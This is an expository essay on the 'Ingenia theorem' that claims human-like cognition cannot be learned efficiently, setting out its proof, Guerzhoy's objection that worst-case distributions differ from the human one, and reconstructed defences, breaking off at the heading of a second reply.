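# Defenses of worst-case framing in proofs that human-like cognition is unlearnable

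## The theorem, its proof and the objection to its choice of distribution

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a program can learn from examples and how long the learning takes. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) applied it to the human mind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They proved what they call the Ingenia theorem, which they take to mean that no efficient method can learn human-like behaviour from examples of it. They concluded that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" of human minds at best, and that it is false to call the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human abilities) inevitable.

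The theorem uses a worst-case framing, which counts a learning problem as hard if every efficient learner fails on at least one distribution that the problem permits. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different examples turn up. Within two months, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected to this framing in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argued that human behaviour follows one particular distribution, and that a proof about arbitrary distributions does not show whether that one is hard to learn. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026. Any defence of the worst-case framing has to start from the theorem's statement and proof, which both depend on a few ideas from complexity theory.

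### Tractable and intractable problems

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the solving time grows with the size of the input, written as n. A problem is tractable if some program always solves it in polynomial time, which means within a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ steps. A problem is intractable if every program that solves it needs a number of steps that outgrows all such powers, as 2ⁿ does. Even when n is only 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

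For most problems of interest, nobody can prove intractability outright. Theorists instead prove it relative to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but they have no proof. They usually show that a problem is hard by reduction, a procedure that turns any solver for problem X into a solver for problem Y. If Y is known to be hard and the procedure is fast, then X must be hard too.

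Hardness of this kind concerns the worst inputs, so a problem can be hard in general but easy when its inputs are restricted. For example, satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. It is NP-hard, but if each condition mentions at most two variables, a well-known program solves every instance in polynomial time.

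Learning theory has a similar convention. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives inputs x with labels f(x). The function f comes from a known class, and the inputs follow an unknown distribution about which the theory assumes nothing. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) describes this as a notable strength of the model, because a guarantee then holds for every distribution. This is a strength of positive results, though, and the Ingenia theorem is a negative one. A single bad distribution is enough to show that a learner does not succeed on all distributions.

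### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues build their argument around a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia collects pairs from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a human might show in it. The task is to find an algorithm A that, given a situation, outputs such a behaviour. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

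In the story, Ingenia works under far better conditions than any real laboratory. She can draw random, unbiased samples, and her data contain no noise, errors or contamination, whereas real developers mostly work with text scraped from the internet and stripped of its context. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and the standard of success is very low. A suitable algorithm also exists, because the proof assumes computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, and whatever computation produces human behaviour is an algorithm of the required kind. These favourable conditions are meant to give a lower bound on the task's difficulty. The argument is that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it cannot be easier for engineers who work with worse data.

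The formal version turns situations and behaviours into strings of zeros and ones. A situation is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can get, and D_n is the distribution for situations of that size. A behaviour is a string of m bits, for some fixed m, and B is the set of all such strings. For each situation s there is a smaller set B_s of behaviours that humans might display in it. Ingenia receives an integer K and a way of sampling from D, and must find a program of length at most K, describing an algorithm A, such that

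Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A responds in a human-like way to a situation drawn at random from D_n. The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing (the paper assumes for simplicity that the number of human-like behaviours is the same for every situation). ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing. Ingenia's method need only meet this standard with probability at least δ(n) over the random sampling.

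Both ε and δ can be any "non-negligible" functions. A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed number d, f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, 1/n² is non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ isn't, because it shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ for every d. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and humans might show two of them in each situation. Guessing then scores 25 percent. If situations are 1,000 bits long (n = 1,000) and the required margin over guessing is 1/n², an algorithm that scored 25.0001 percent would pass. Nobody would call that algorithm human-like, but the requirement is deliberately weak because an impossibility result is stronger when the task is easier.

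The limit K is the amount of memory Ingenia has for storing a program. K can be arbitrarily large, and if Ingenia buys more memory, the same problem arises with a larger K. The paper also fixes a language for writing the programs, which must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines. It allows the assumption that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, so any difficulty the theorem reveals lies in finding the algorithm rather than running it.

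### How the proof works

The proof borrows its hardness from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance of it supplies a way to sample from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, the label. It also supplies an integer k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k predicts the label perfectly: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
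2. No program of size at most k, efficient or otherwise, does appreciably better than a coin toss: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)) for every such M.

The question is which case holds. The constant δ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the function δ(n) in AI-by-Learning. The extra term in case 2 is tiny. With δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, it equals 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, while a non-negligible margin such as 1/n² is 10⁻⁸.

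In a 2022 paper on the NP-hardness of learning programs, Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is hard to tell perfection from coin-tossing, and van Rooij and colleagues take the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance from him. The difficulty is computing time rather than a shortage of data. Suppose case 1 holds with k = 1,000 bits. A standard counting argument shows that about 70,000 samples are enough to ensure, with 99.9 percent confidence, that any program within the limit that fits all of them will be right at least 99 percent of the time on new inputs. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs within the limit, too many to try one by one, and Hirahara's result means that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do the search for every distribution. The 2024 paper warns that scaling up would consume astronomical amounts of time and of samples. The warning about time follows from the theorem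 as stated, but the warning about samples does not, at least where a short perfect program exists.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some learning method 𝕄 solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The reduction takes any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and presents it to 𝕄 as Ingenia's problem, with the strings x as situations, the labels 0 and 1 as the only two behaviours, and the size limit K equal to k. One of the two labels is right, so guessing scores 1/2. The reduction runs 𝕄 on samples from the instance to get a program A, then counts how often A labels fresh samples correctly. Because 𝕄 may succeed only occasionally, the reduction repeats this cycle many times and keeps the program with the highest score. If that program beats 1/2 by a non-negligible margin, the reduction outputs case 1. Otherwise it outputs case 2.

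In case 1, a perfect program of size at most k exists, so the task given to 𝕄 has a solution, and by assumption each run has probability at least δ(n) of yielding a program that beats guessing by ε(n). If δ(n) is 1/nᵈ, the chance that n^(d+1) runs all fail is below e⁻ⁿ. The number of fresh samples needed to detect a margin of ε(n) grows roughly as 1/ε(n)², which is also polynomial. The procedure therefore finds a program that beats guessing, detects its advantage, and correctly answers case 1. In case 2, no program within the size limit has any real advantage over a coin flip, so every candidate 𝕄 returns tests at about one half and the procedure correctly answers case 2.

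An efficient learner for AI-by-Learning would thus yield an efficient procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules out any such procedure, and therefore any such learner.

The argument depends on the size limit. In case 2, only programs of size at most k are sure to predict the labels badly, and a longer program might predict them well. A method that needs more room than the shortest perfect program could therefore make the test give the wrong answer, and the proof as sketched does not rule this out. The result covers learners that can work within any limit they are given, including tight ones.

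The proof's contradiction also depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that procedures like the one above, which toss coins and have a small chance of error, can solve in polynomial time. The assumption implies the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time without randomness. Nobody has proved either statement, but most theorists believe both.

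Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, questions whether a physicalist can rely on P ≠ NP in this debate. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument counts against the very broad thesis that no physical process can feasibly give rise to human-level language. It is much weaker against the Ingenia theorem, which is about finding a program from samples of behaviour, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour. Intractability also describes how the resources needed grow as n increases, and it does not give the probability of a single event. The theorem can therefore keep its assumption, though it faces a more serious difficulty.

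### The claim proved and the claim announced

According to its abstract, the 2024 paper formally proves that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, but the reduction establishes a different claim. Both claims appear below, where 𝕄 ranges over efficient learners and "fails" means that a learner does not meet the success condition of AI-by-Learning.

| | The claim proved | The headline claim |
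|---|---|---|
| In words | Every efficient learner fails on some sampleable distribution. | Every efficient learner fails on the human distribution. |
| In logical form | For every 𝕄 there is a D such that 𝕄 fails on D. | For every 𝕄, 𝕄 fails on D_human. |
| What would refute it | One efficient learner that succeeds on all sampleable distributions | One efficient learner that succeeds on human behaviour |

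"Sampleable" here means that a program can draw examples from the distribution in polynomial time. A defender of the theorem can use this restriction. If human behaviour is sampleable, the headline claim implies the proved one, because the human distribution would then be a sampleable distribution on which every learner fails. The proved claim does not imply the headline claim.

In a toy example, situations are random strings of 1,000 bits, and the behaviour always equals one particular bit, say the 417th. A simple learner draws 50 samples, compares each of the 1,000 positions with the behaviour, and keeps those that match every time. A wrong position survives this test with probability 1/2⁵⁰, so the chance that any wrong position survives is below one in a trillion. This distribution is sampleable, and the theorem covers it. The learner succeeds on it within a fraction of a second, but the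 theorem remains true because the same learner fails on some other distribution. Human behaviour is nothing like a single bit of a string, but we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the human distribution is learnable.

Guerzhoy summarises the proof as showing that there exist polynomial-time sampleable functions that systems like today's language models cannot learn, which suggests that all such learners fail on the same fixed set of functions. The reduction shows the weaker claim that for every learner, some distribution defeats it. Nothing in the proof sketch requires two learners to share such a distribution, so a method that does badly on one may do well on the distribution that defeats another method. Even the stronger claim would not establish the headline claim, because it would leave open whether the human distribution is one of the unlearnable ones.

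The gap also appears inside the reduction. Suppose 𝕄 is a learner that is good at predicting human behaviour and little else, and suppose it receives samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance instance in which case 1 holds, so that a perfect short program exists. These samples look nothing like human behaviour, and 𝕄 returns programs that are right half the time. The test finds no advantage, so the procedure wrongly outputs case 2. The procedure therefore does not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and 𝕄's success at predicting human behaviour does not contradict Hirahara's result. Guerzhoy thinks that if any learner of human behaviour exists, it is probably of this kind, competent on human data but not on arbitrary data.

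The theorem also does not support the argument that the human distribution is probably hard because most distributions are. Complexity theorists distinguish worst-case hardness, where every efficient program fails on some input, from average-case hardness, where efficient programs fail on a substantial share of inputs drawn in some specified way. Nobody knows whether the first implies the second for problems in NP. Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours, and in one of them NP-hard problems have hard instances that rarely come up. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima study another of the five, in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions (easy to compute and hard to invert) do not exist. They show that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to approximate the length of the shortest suitable program in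 a certain kind of learning task. The theory of average-case hardness for learning programs therefore needs theorems beyond the worst-case result that the Ingenia proof uses. Even a proof that typical distributions are hard would not settle whether the human distribution is hard, because it was not chosen at random.

### One letter for two distributions

The proof in the 2024 paper supports the first claim, but the paper's headline is the second. Guerzhoy attributes this to the notation. He argues that the letter D stands for two different things in the paper, and that the argument switches from one to the other without justifying the step.

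The text supports him. Where van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem, they write that D "captures possible behaviours b that humans may display in different possible situations s". In their overview, Ingenia samples from "the true distribution". In these passages D is the human distribution. The later formal definition of AI-by-Learning requires only "a way of sampling from a distribution", and only the surrounding prose and the problem's name connect it to humans. The proof sketch then takes "an arbitrary instance" of Perfect-vs-Chance and gives the learner samples from whatever distribution that instance contains. In the appendix, as Guerzhoy quotes it, the supposed learner has to work "regardless of the distribution D", and D can now be any distribution that a program can sample.

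The authors describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural and as having "no special connection to human cognition". That is acceptable in a reduction, since reductions often start from unnatural problems. But a reduction must map each instance of the borrowed problem to an instance of the target problem. If the target is learning from human behaviour, each strange distribution has to become a distribution of human behaviour. The Ingenia proof has no such step. It relabels the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

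Guerzhoy presents a dilemma. If D is arbitrary, the proof works, but it concerns the general problem of learning a function from examples, and "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for that problem. It has been common knowledge since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions cannot be learned efficiently. If D is the human distribution, the name fits, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the problem. Guerzhoy is perhaps a little quick with the first case, since "well-known" undersells Hirahara's 2022 result, a specific and recent theorem about the difficulty of finding short programs. But the new result is Hirahara's, and it concerns programs in general.

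The model's idealisations do not close the gap, although the paper presents the model as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data, free choice of method and a very low bar do make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, and a task that is intractable with such help is also intractable without it. But the method must also work for every distribution, which makes the job harder, possibly much harder, than learning from human beings alone. A model that makes a task easier in some respects and harder in another gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the original. I think this is the simplest way to see that the gap matters, and it does not depend on any view about how orderly human behaviour is.

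Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured and that many distributions can be excluded in advance. For example, if the situations are chess positions and the behaviours are human moves, any candidate for D has to respect the rules of chess. He adds that the same proof, applied to image recognition instead of AGI, would rule out something that machines already do. He also points out that a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of the human distribution. No such definition exists yet, so Perfect-vs-Chance can't yet be reduced to the problem of learning human behaviour.

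Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and the objection applies there too. They argue in part that a piecemeal approach cannot work, because if engineers could efficiently model each capacity and efficiently join the models, they could efficiently model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. This inference is valid if the theorem covers human cognition. If it covers only arbitrary distributions, an efficient piecemeal approach would not contradict it.

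Guerzhoy leaves open whether machines can learn to behave like people. "We have also not proven the negation", he writes, and he agrees with the 2024 paper that nobody has a proof that AGI is inevitable. He allows that people may never find a learning method suited to human behaviour, and says only that, to his knowledge, no one has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible. His argument is therefore not evidence that machines can learn human-like behaviour, though the Ingenia theorem also does not prove that they cannot.

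Defenders of the worst-case framing can make three replies. First, nobody knows the true distribution of human behaviour, so an engineer needs a method that will work whatever that distribution turns out to be. Second, general intelligence has to cope with new and changing situations, so success on one fixed distribution would not amount to human-like cognition. Third, critics who appeal to the structure of human behaviour have not said what that structure is or how an efficient learner could exploit it.

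## First reply: the engineer does not know the true distribution

Guerzhoy objects that the theorem covers every sampleable distribution when only the human one matters. A defender can answer that Dr. Ingenia can't use what sets the human distribution apart, because she doesn't know that distribution. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, but neither she nor anyone else has a description of the distribution behind them.

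This reply comes in three versions. The first is that Ingenia does not know the true distribution, so she needs a method that works for every distribution. The second is that the critics' request makes no sense, because complexity theory classifies families of problems and a single distribution has no complexity to measure. The third is that some learner may suit human behaviour, but the search for it could itself be intractable.

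### A method that works whatever the distribution is

Van Rooij and colleagues require a learning method that works on every distribution, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in the version of his reply titled *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The following argument for that requirement is a reconstruction. The engineer, Ingenia, has to choose a method before she knows what her data are like. If she picks one that works only on some distributions, she has no assurance that the human distribution is among them. She can therefore trust only a method that works on all distributions, and the theorem rules out any efficient method of that kind.

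This conclusion is weaker than the paper's main claim, since a method that Ingenia has no reason to trust might still succeed. But it would support the paper's case against inevitability. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-like AI inevitable must prove both that a tractable procedure for producing it can exist and that they have that procedure. If engineers had to look for a universal method because they don't know the true distribution, nobody could ever meet this standard.

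The argument mistakenly treats "unknown" as "could be anything". Suppose someone has forgotten the four-digit code of a lock. If she remembers nothing, she has 10,000 codes to try. If she remembers that it was a day and month, she has 366. If she remembers that it was the birthday of one of her five cousins, she has at most five. She doesn't know the code in any of these cases, but in the last one she can open the lock within a minute.

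The candidate class is the set of distributions that could be the human one, given everything people know about human behaviour. Ingenia needs a method that works on this class, which may be much smaller than the class of all sampleable distributions. Her problem is hard in the theorem's sense only if every efficient learner fails on at least one distribution in the candidate class. The proof shows only that every efficient learner fails on some sampleable distribution, which may be one that nobody would mistake for human behaviour.

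Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example that also shows how much the candidate class matters. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Each bowl is then a string of three bits, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In Ingenia's terms, the strings are situations and the labels are behaviours. Suppose that she has seen six of the eight answers:

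| Situation | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |

Four of the 256 rules fit the six known answers, one for each way of filling the two gaps. Most people would fill both with a 1, because the behaviour has matched the middle bit every time, but the rule "1 if the first bit is 0 and the middle bit is 1" also fits and puts a 0 in both. If any of the 256 rules might be the true one, the six answers don't help Ingenia predict the remaining two, because whatever she predicts will be completely right under one of the four rules, completely wrong under another and half right under the other two.

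Now suppose Ingenia knows that the behaviour always copies one of the three bits, but not which one. If she can choose her questions, the answers for 100 and 010 are enough. A 1 for 100 means the rule copies the first bit, a 1 for 010 means it copies the middle bit, and two 0s mean it copies the last. If she has to take situations at random, ten draws leave less than a 0.2 percent chance that a wrong bit still fits all the answers. She didn't know the true rule in either case, but with the smaller candidate class she could find it almost at once.

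The oatmeal example illustrates a lack of data, whereas the Ingenia theorem concerns computing time. In the example, a computer can check all 256 rules instantly, but four of them fit Ingenia's data. In the hard cases behind the theorem, a modest number of samples is enough to identify a good program, but there are too many programs to search. A second example is needed to show that the candidate class also affects computing time.

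Let the situations be strings of 1,000 bits, and let the behaviour be 1 whenever an odd number of the bits in some secret set of positions are 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible secret sets, or about 10³⁰¹, so Ingenia can't try them one by one, but each sample gives her a linear equation about which positions belong to the set. With 1,020 random samples, the chance that more than one set still fits is below one in a million. The elimination method that students learn for solving simultaneous equations then finds the right set in about a billion steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Ingenia's data contain no errors, but if a tenth of the labels were wrong, elimination would fail, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method to replace it. Both problems have the same number of candidates, so the size of a candidate class doesn't determine how hard it is to search. The difficulty depends on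 whether the candidates share a regularity that an efficient learner can exploit.

The reply from ignorance could therefore be right. If Ingenia's knowledge left her with a class as hard as the class of all short programs, she would have no efficient method with a guarantee. But a defender would have to prove that the class is that hard, and her ignorance alone doesn't prove it.

Ingenia can also do without a guarantee. The theorem's proof includes a quick way to check whether a program has learned anything, by counting its successes on fresh samples. Suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, so that guessing scores 50 percent. If a program scores 60 percent on 1,000 fresh situations, luck is very unlikely to explain the result, since the score is more than six standard deviations above chance. Ingenia can run this check without knowing the distribution.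 She can try one method after another on human data and keep whichever works, even if she could not have predicted that it would.

### The complexity of a single distribution

The next version of the reply, also a reconstruction, is that the critics' objection would apply to any result in complexity theory. The field describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow over an infinite family of inputs, and a single input has no growth to describe. If the critics want a theorem about the human distribution alone, complexity theory can't provide it.

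A simple construction supports this reply. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a computational process, so some program, A\*, produces it. A learner that ignores its data and prints A\* always succeeds, and its running time is the same for every n. AI-by-Learning therefore has an efficient learner for the human distribution. The same construction works for any fixed distribution that has a suitable program of fixed length.

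For a fixed target, an efficient learner does exist, but nobody can use it because nobody knows what A\* is. It exists in the same sense as a program that prints next Saturday's winning lottery numbers. One of the programs that print six numbers will turn out to be that program, but nobody can tell which one before the draw, so it doesn't help anyone choose a ticket.

The obvious repair is to require that the learner know nothing about the human distribution in advance, but this changes less than one might expect. Let Ingenia go through all programs in order of length, test each on fresh samples with a limit on its running time, and stop at the first that passes. If A\* is L bits long, she will try at most about 2^(L+1) programs. Each test takes polynomial time, and L doesn't grow with n, because the human mind behind A\* has a fixed size. Her total time is a fixed number multiplied by a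 polynomial in n, which counts as tractable. The fixed number is absurd, however. If A\* were only a million bits long, it would be about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. (The theorem isn't in danger, because in Perfect-vs-Chance the size limit k can grow along with n, and then 2ᵏ is no longer a fixed number.)

Taken literally, the headline claim that every efficient learner fails on the human distribution is false on the paper's own assumptions, since the learner that prints A\* succeeds. This result is also a problem for Guerzhoy, who thinks it conceptually possible to attempt a reduction from a known hard problem to learning from genuine human behaviour. If "genuine human behaviour" means one fixed distribution, no such reduction can succeed unless the hard problem is in fact easy. His comparison with satisfiability has the same flaw. He is right that the NP-completeness of satisfiability does not show that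 a specific instance is intractable, but strictly speaking no specific instance is intractable, because a program can have the answer written into it.

The defender is right that a theorem of this kind needs a class of distributions, and the class can't be small. If it had one distribution for each of the eight billion people alive, a learner could store eight billion programs and test them in turn, and the running time would again be a constant multiplied by a polynomial. The class has to keep growing richer as n increases. That doesn't mean it has to include all sampleable distributions. It could, for instance, contain only those that some possible human community might produce. A theorem about that class would still belong to complexity theory and would also apply to people.

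Hardness results about creativity leave the same choice open. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* studies learners that must produce new works of some kind after seeing examples. In its musical illustration, Beethoven's distribution differs from John Lennon's, and the learner should pick up either style from examples. The central result is that if PAC learning over efficiently sampleable inputs has no polynomial-time algorithm, then learning to create has none either. Composers appear only in the illustration, while the result covers "complete" classes, such as every distribution that a logical circuit of size n² can sample. Most of those distributions sound nothing like music, and a learner that failed on some of them might still do well on every real composer.

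### Why the class of sampleable distributions?

Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the class in one way. Even where the proof treats D as arbitrary, D must be a distribution that can be sampled in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, the 2024 paper and its first author both imply that this restriction is significant. The restriction has a good motive. The paper allows that all human cognitive processes may be tractable, a thesis that van Rooij defended in 2008. If they are, and if situations also arise through some efficient process, then a program could in principle generate human behaviour in polynomial time. The human distribution would then belong to the class, as it must for the theorem to bear on it.

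Sampleability is also a substantial restriction. Some learning problems require exponentially many examples when the inputs can follow any distribution, but become solvable in polynomial time when the inputs must come from an efficient sampler. The hard distributions in those problems are too complicated for any efficient process to generate. The Ingenia theorem does not rely on such distributions, because its hard cases remain under this restriction.

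Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still admits a great many distributions that aren't human. It allows a distribution full of syntactically invalid strings that people would hardly ever produce, and one in which a cryptographic function scrambles the situation to produce the behaviour. A program that simulates a washing machine also defines a sampleable distribution, with buttons as situations and spin cycles as behaviours. Being sampleable is at best a necessary condition for being human behaviour. Guerzhoy also considers the suggestion that the human distribution is "almost" arbitrary, and says that a proof of this would be highly interesting but that the 2024 paper doesn't contain one.

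His answer shows that the class is too wide, but it doesn't show that a narrower class would be easy. Suppose Ingenia rules out all distributions that contain ungrammatical strings. This removes an enormous number of candidates but makes the problem no easier, because any hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance can be rewritten as a conversation in a café. A waiter reads out a list of n drinks, saying "tea" for each 0 in the string and "coffee" for each 1. The customer answers "Yes, please" if the label is 1 and "No, thank you" if it is 0. Every sentence is now ordinary English. If the programming language has the translation built in, the programs don't get any longer and the proof still works. Learning from arbitrary sampleable distributions over grammatical English is therefore as hard as learning from arbitrary sampleable distributions.

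The rules of chess, which Guerzhoy gives as another example of structure, have the same problem. A player who always makes legal moves could still choose between two of them by running an arbitrary program on the position. To use the structure of human behaviour against the theorem, critics have to appeal to something that excludes such players and customers. Real people plausibly aren't like this, since nobody decides whether to have a drink by applying an arbitrary program to a list of a thousand others, but that judgment depends on knowing what people are like, which can't be learned from grammar or the rules of chess.

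The candidate-class test is therefore inconclusive so far. The defender has shown that hard cases can remain even when there is a lot of structure, but, as the critic has shown, nobody has found any among distributions that look at all human.

### Is the search for the right bias intractable?

Two learners can draw different conclusions from the same data because each has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Someone who filled both gaps in the oatmeal table with a 1 showed a bias towards simple rules. Guerzhoy allows that a blind search might be intractable, but points out that a learner may have a bias that happens to suit human behaviour. The remaining version of the reply is that Ingenia would still have to find such a learner. There are endlessly many possible biases, and finding the right one might be as hard as the original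 problem.

This version is also a reconstruction, though one passage in the 2024 paper comes close to it. Van Rooij and colleagues write that one can treat building human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities, and that nobody can promise success without a tractable way to conduct the search. In their formal model, however, Ingenia has access, "magically and at no cost", to every learning method, present or future, so this search takes no effort. The theorem is about how those methods perform once she has them, not how hard it is to find a good one. An argument about that difficulty needs further support.

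Defenders might turn to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. People often summarise them as the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the idea with three days of oatmeal, each of which can be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A forecaster predicts each day's result from the days before, and there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to do so. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each is wrong half the time, whether it expects the past to continue, expects the opposite or always predicts T.

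On Wolpert's reading, this undermines even respected methods such as cross-validation, which chooses the learner that does best on data held back for testing. If all learning algorithms are equivalent, cross-validation is no better justified than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the learner that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading. The average is the same for every forecaster because it gives all eight histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that an independent toss of a fair coin decides whether there is oatmeal each day. Under that assumption, yesterday's breakfast contains no information about today's, so nobody can learn anything. They call the assumption unmotivated and say it can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They conclude, more modestly, that no algorithm can learn everything from data alone and that every learning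 algorithm must have some inductive bias.

They go on to argue that many standard algorithms have no fixed bias of their own. These algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth trying. The bias comes from the model, and the algorithm is justified relative to that model, in that it will do about as well as the best hypothesis in the set. So nobody has to first prove that the world in general is suited to learning. They draw on philosophers who think that inductive reasoning needs only local justification, from what people know about the matter at hand.

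Ingenia's search for a bias therefore looks less hopeless, because a model can be wrong and still be useful. In the three-bit example, suppose her model contains only the three rules that copy a bit. If the true behaviour is the majority of the three bits, all of her hypotheses are false, but each agrees with the majority in six of the eight situations. She will score 75 percent, when guessing scores 50. AI-by-Learning requires only slightly better than guessing, so this is easily enough. If the true behaviour were instead 1 whenever an odd number of the bits are 1, each copying rule would be right in exactly four of the eight situations, which is no better than guessing. Ingenia doesn't need the one correct bias, but she does need a useful one, and she can test whether hers is.

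The no-free-lunch theorems can't show that finding such a bias takes too long, because they apply equally to a forecaster with unlimited computing power.

A defender can make a stronger argument from the Ingenia theorem itself. Suppose some efficient procedure could take samples from any sampleable distribution that has a suitable short program and produce an efficient learner for that distribution. Ingenia could solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time by running this procedure and then the learner it produced. The theorem rules this out, so no such procedure exists. The search for a suitable bias is therefore intractable in general, which matters to anyone hoping to fully automate the matching of learners to data of every kind.

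But "in general" again means over all sampleable distributions. Engineers who want to imitate people need to find only one suitable bias, and only once. They can also draw on psychology, linguistics and decades of trial and error, none of which is available for an arbitrary distribution. The argument about the search for a bias has the same gap as the argument about the search for a program, and closing it requires the same candidate-class test.

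Guerzhoy thinks that no purely mathematical argument could show that learning is impossible in our universe. In his view, whether machines can learn by induction is a contingent fact, and anyone who denies that they can has to give evidence about our universe.

Guerzhoy's 2026 argument against relying on P ≠ NP starts from one piece of evidence about our universe, that it has people in it. He mentions that the claim that people were exponentially unlikely to appear could be accepted by appealing to an anthropic selection effect. However rare planets with people are, anyone who wonders about the matter must be on one. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, a position that is merely uncommon among theorists.

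A newborn child can be regarded as a learner with a bias that suits human behaviour. Within a few years the child talks and behaves much as other people do, after seeing only a tiny part of what there is to see. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then evolution, a physical process, has already found at least one suitable bias.

Evolution had a different task from Ingenia's and no samples of human behaviour to start from. It worked through some organisms leaving more descendants than others, over billions of years and across a whole planet. So its success doesn't show that anyone can find the bias from behavioural data in a reasonable time. Evolution also didn't have to produce humans in particular. Drawing a ball from an urn is easy if any number will do, but drawing a number named in advance may take a very long time. If evolution had produced some other intelligent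 animal, that animal could now be making the same argument about itself.

Evolution's success refutes the extreme position that no physical process could ever arrive at a learner suited to human behaviour. It leaves open how long engineers would need to find one. They have much less time than evolution had, but they can use an enormous supply of examples of human behaviour, which evolution lacked.

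### Why ignorance doesn't give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues' model gives a lower bound on the real difficulty of building human-like AI only if learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from people. Guerzhoy points out that they didn't prove this.

The reply from ignorance is that real engineers don't know the human distribution any more than Ingenia does. If that ignorance requires them to cope with every distribution, then doing so is part of the real task, and the model hasn't added a requirement of its own.

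However, the engineer's ignorance doesn't change how hard the task is. Suppose two engineers run the same learner on the same human data, and one has a proof that it will work while the other only hopes it will. The learner takes the same time for both and produces the same program. Only the first engineer can predict her success, but a lower bound on difficulty concerns how much computation the task requires, which doesn't depend on what either engineer knows. Similarly, if the woman with the forgotten code happens to start with her cousins' birthdays, the lock opens by the fifth attempt, whether or not she had any reason to start there.

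The worst-case framing also gives Ingenia an opponent that real engineers don't have. In the theorem, the method comes first, and the distribution that defeats it comes second and can depend on the method. This is like playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who sees your hand before choosing their own, so you lose every round. An engineer who doesn't know the human distribution is playing against a hand that is hidden but already fixed. Her first guess may well lose, but she can play again, and the hand won't change to beat her. Human behaviour took shape long before anyone designed a learning algorithm, and nothing about it was chosen to make those algorithms fail.

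A worst-case result also gives only an upper bound on the time needed in the human case, because a method takes at least as long on the hardest distribution in a class as on any other. To get a lower bound without knowing which candidate is the true distribution, a defender would have to show that even the easiest candidate is hard, in which case the engineer's ignorance wouldn't matter. The Ingenia theorem doesn't establish anything about the easiest candidate, and no theorem of this form could show it to be hard, because of the learner that simply prints A\*.

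## Second reply: general intelligence must handle new and changing situations

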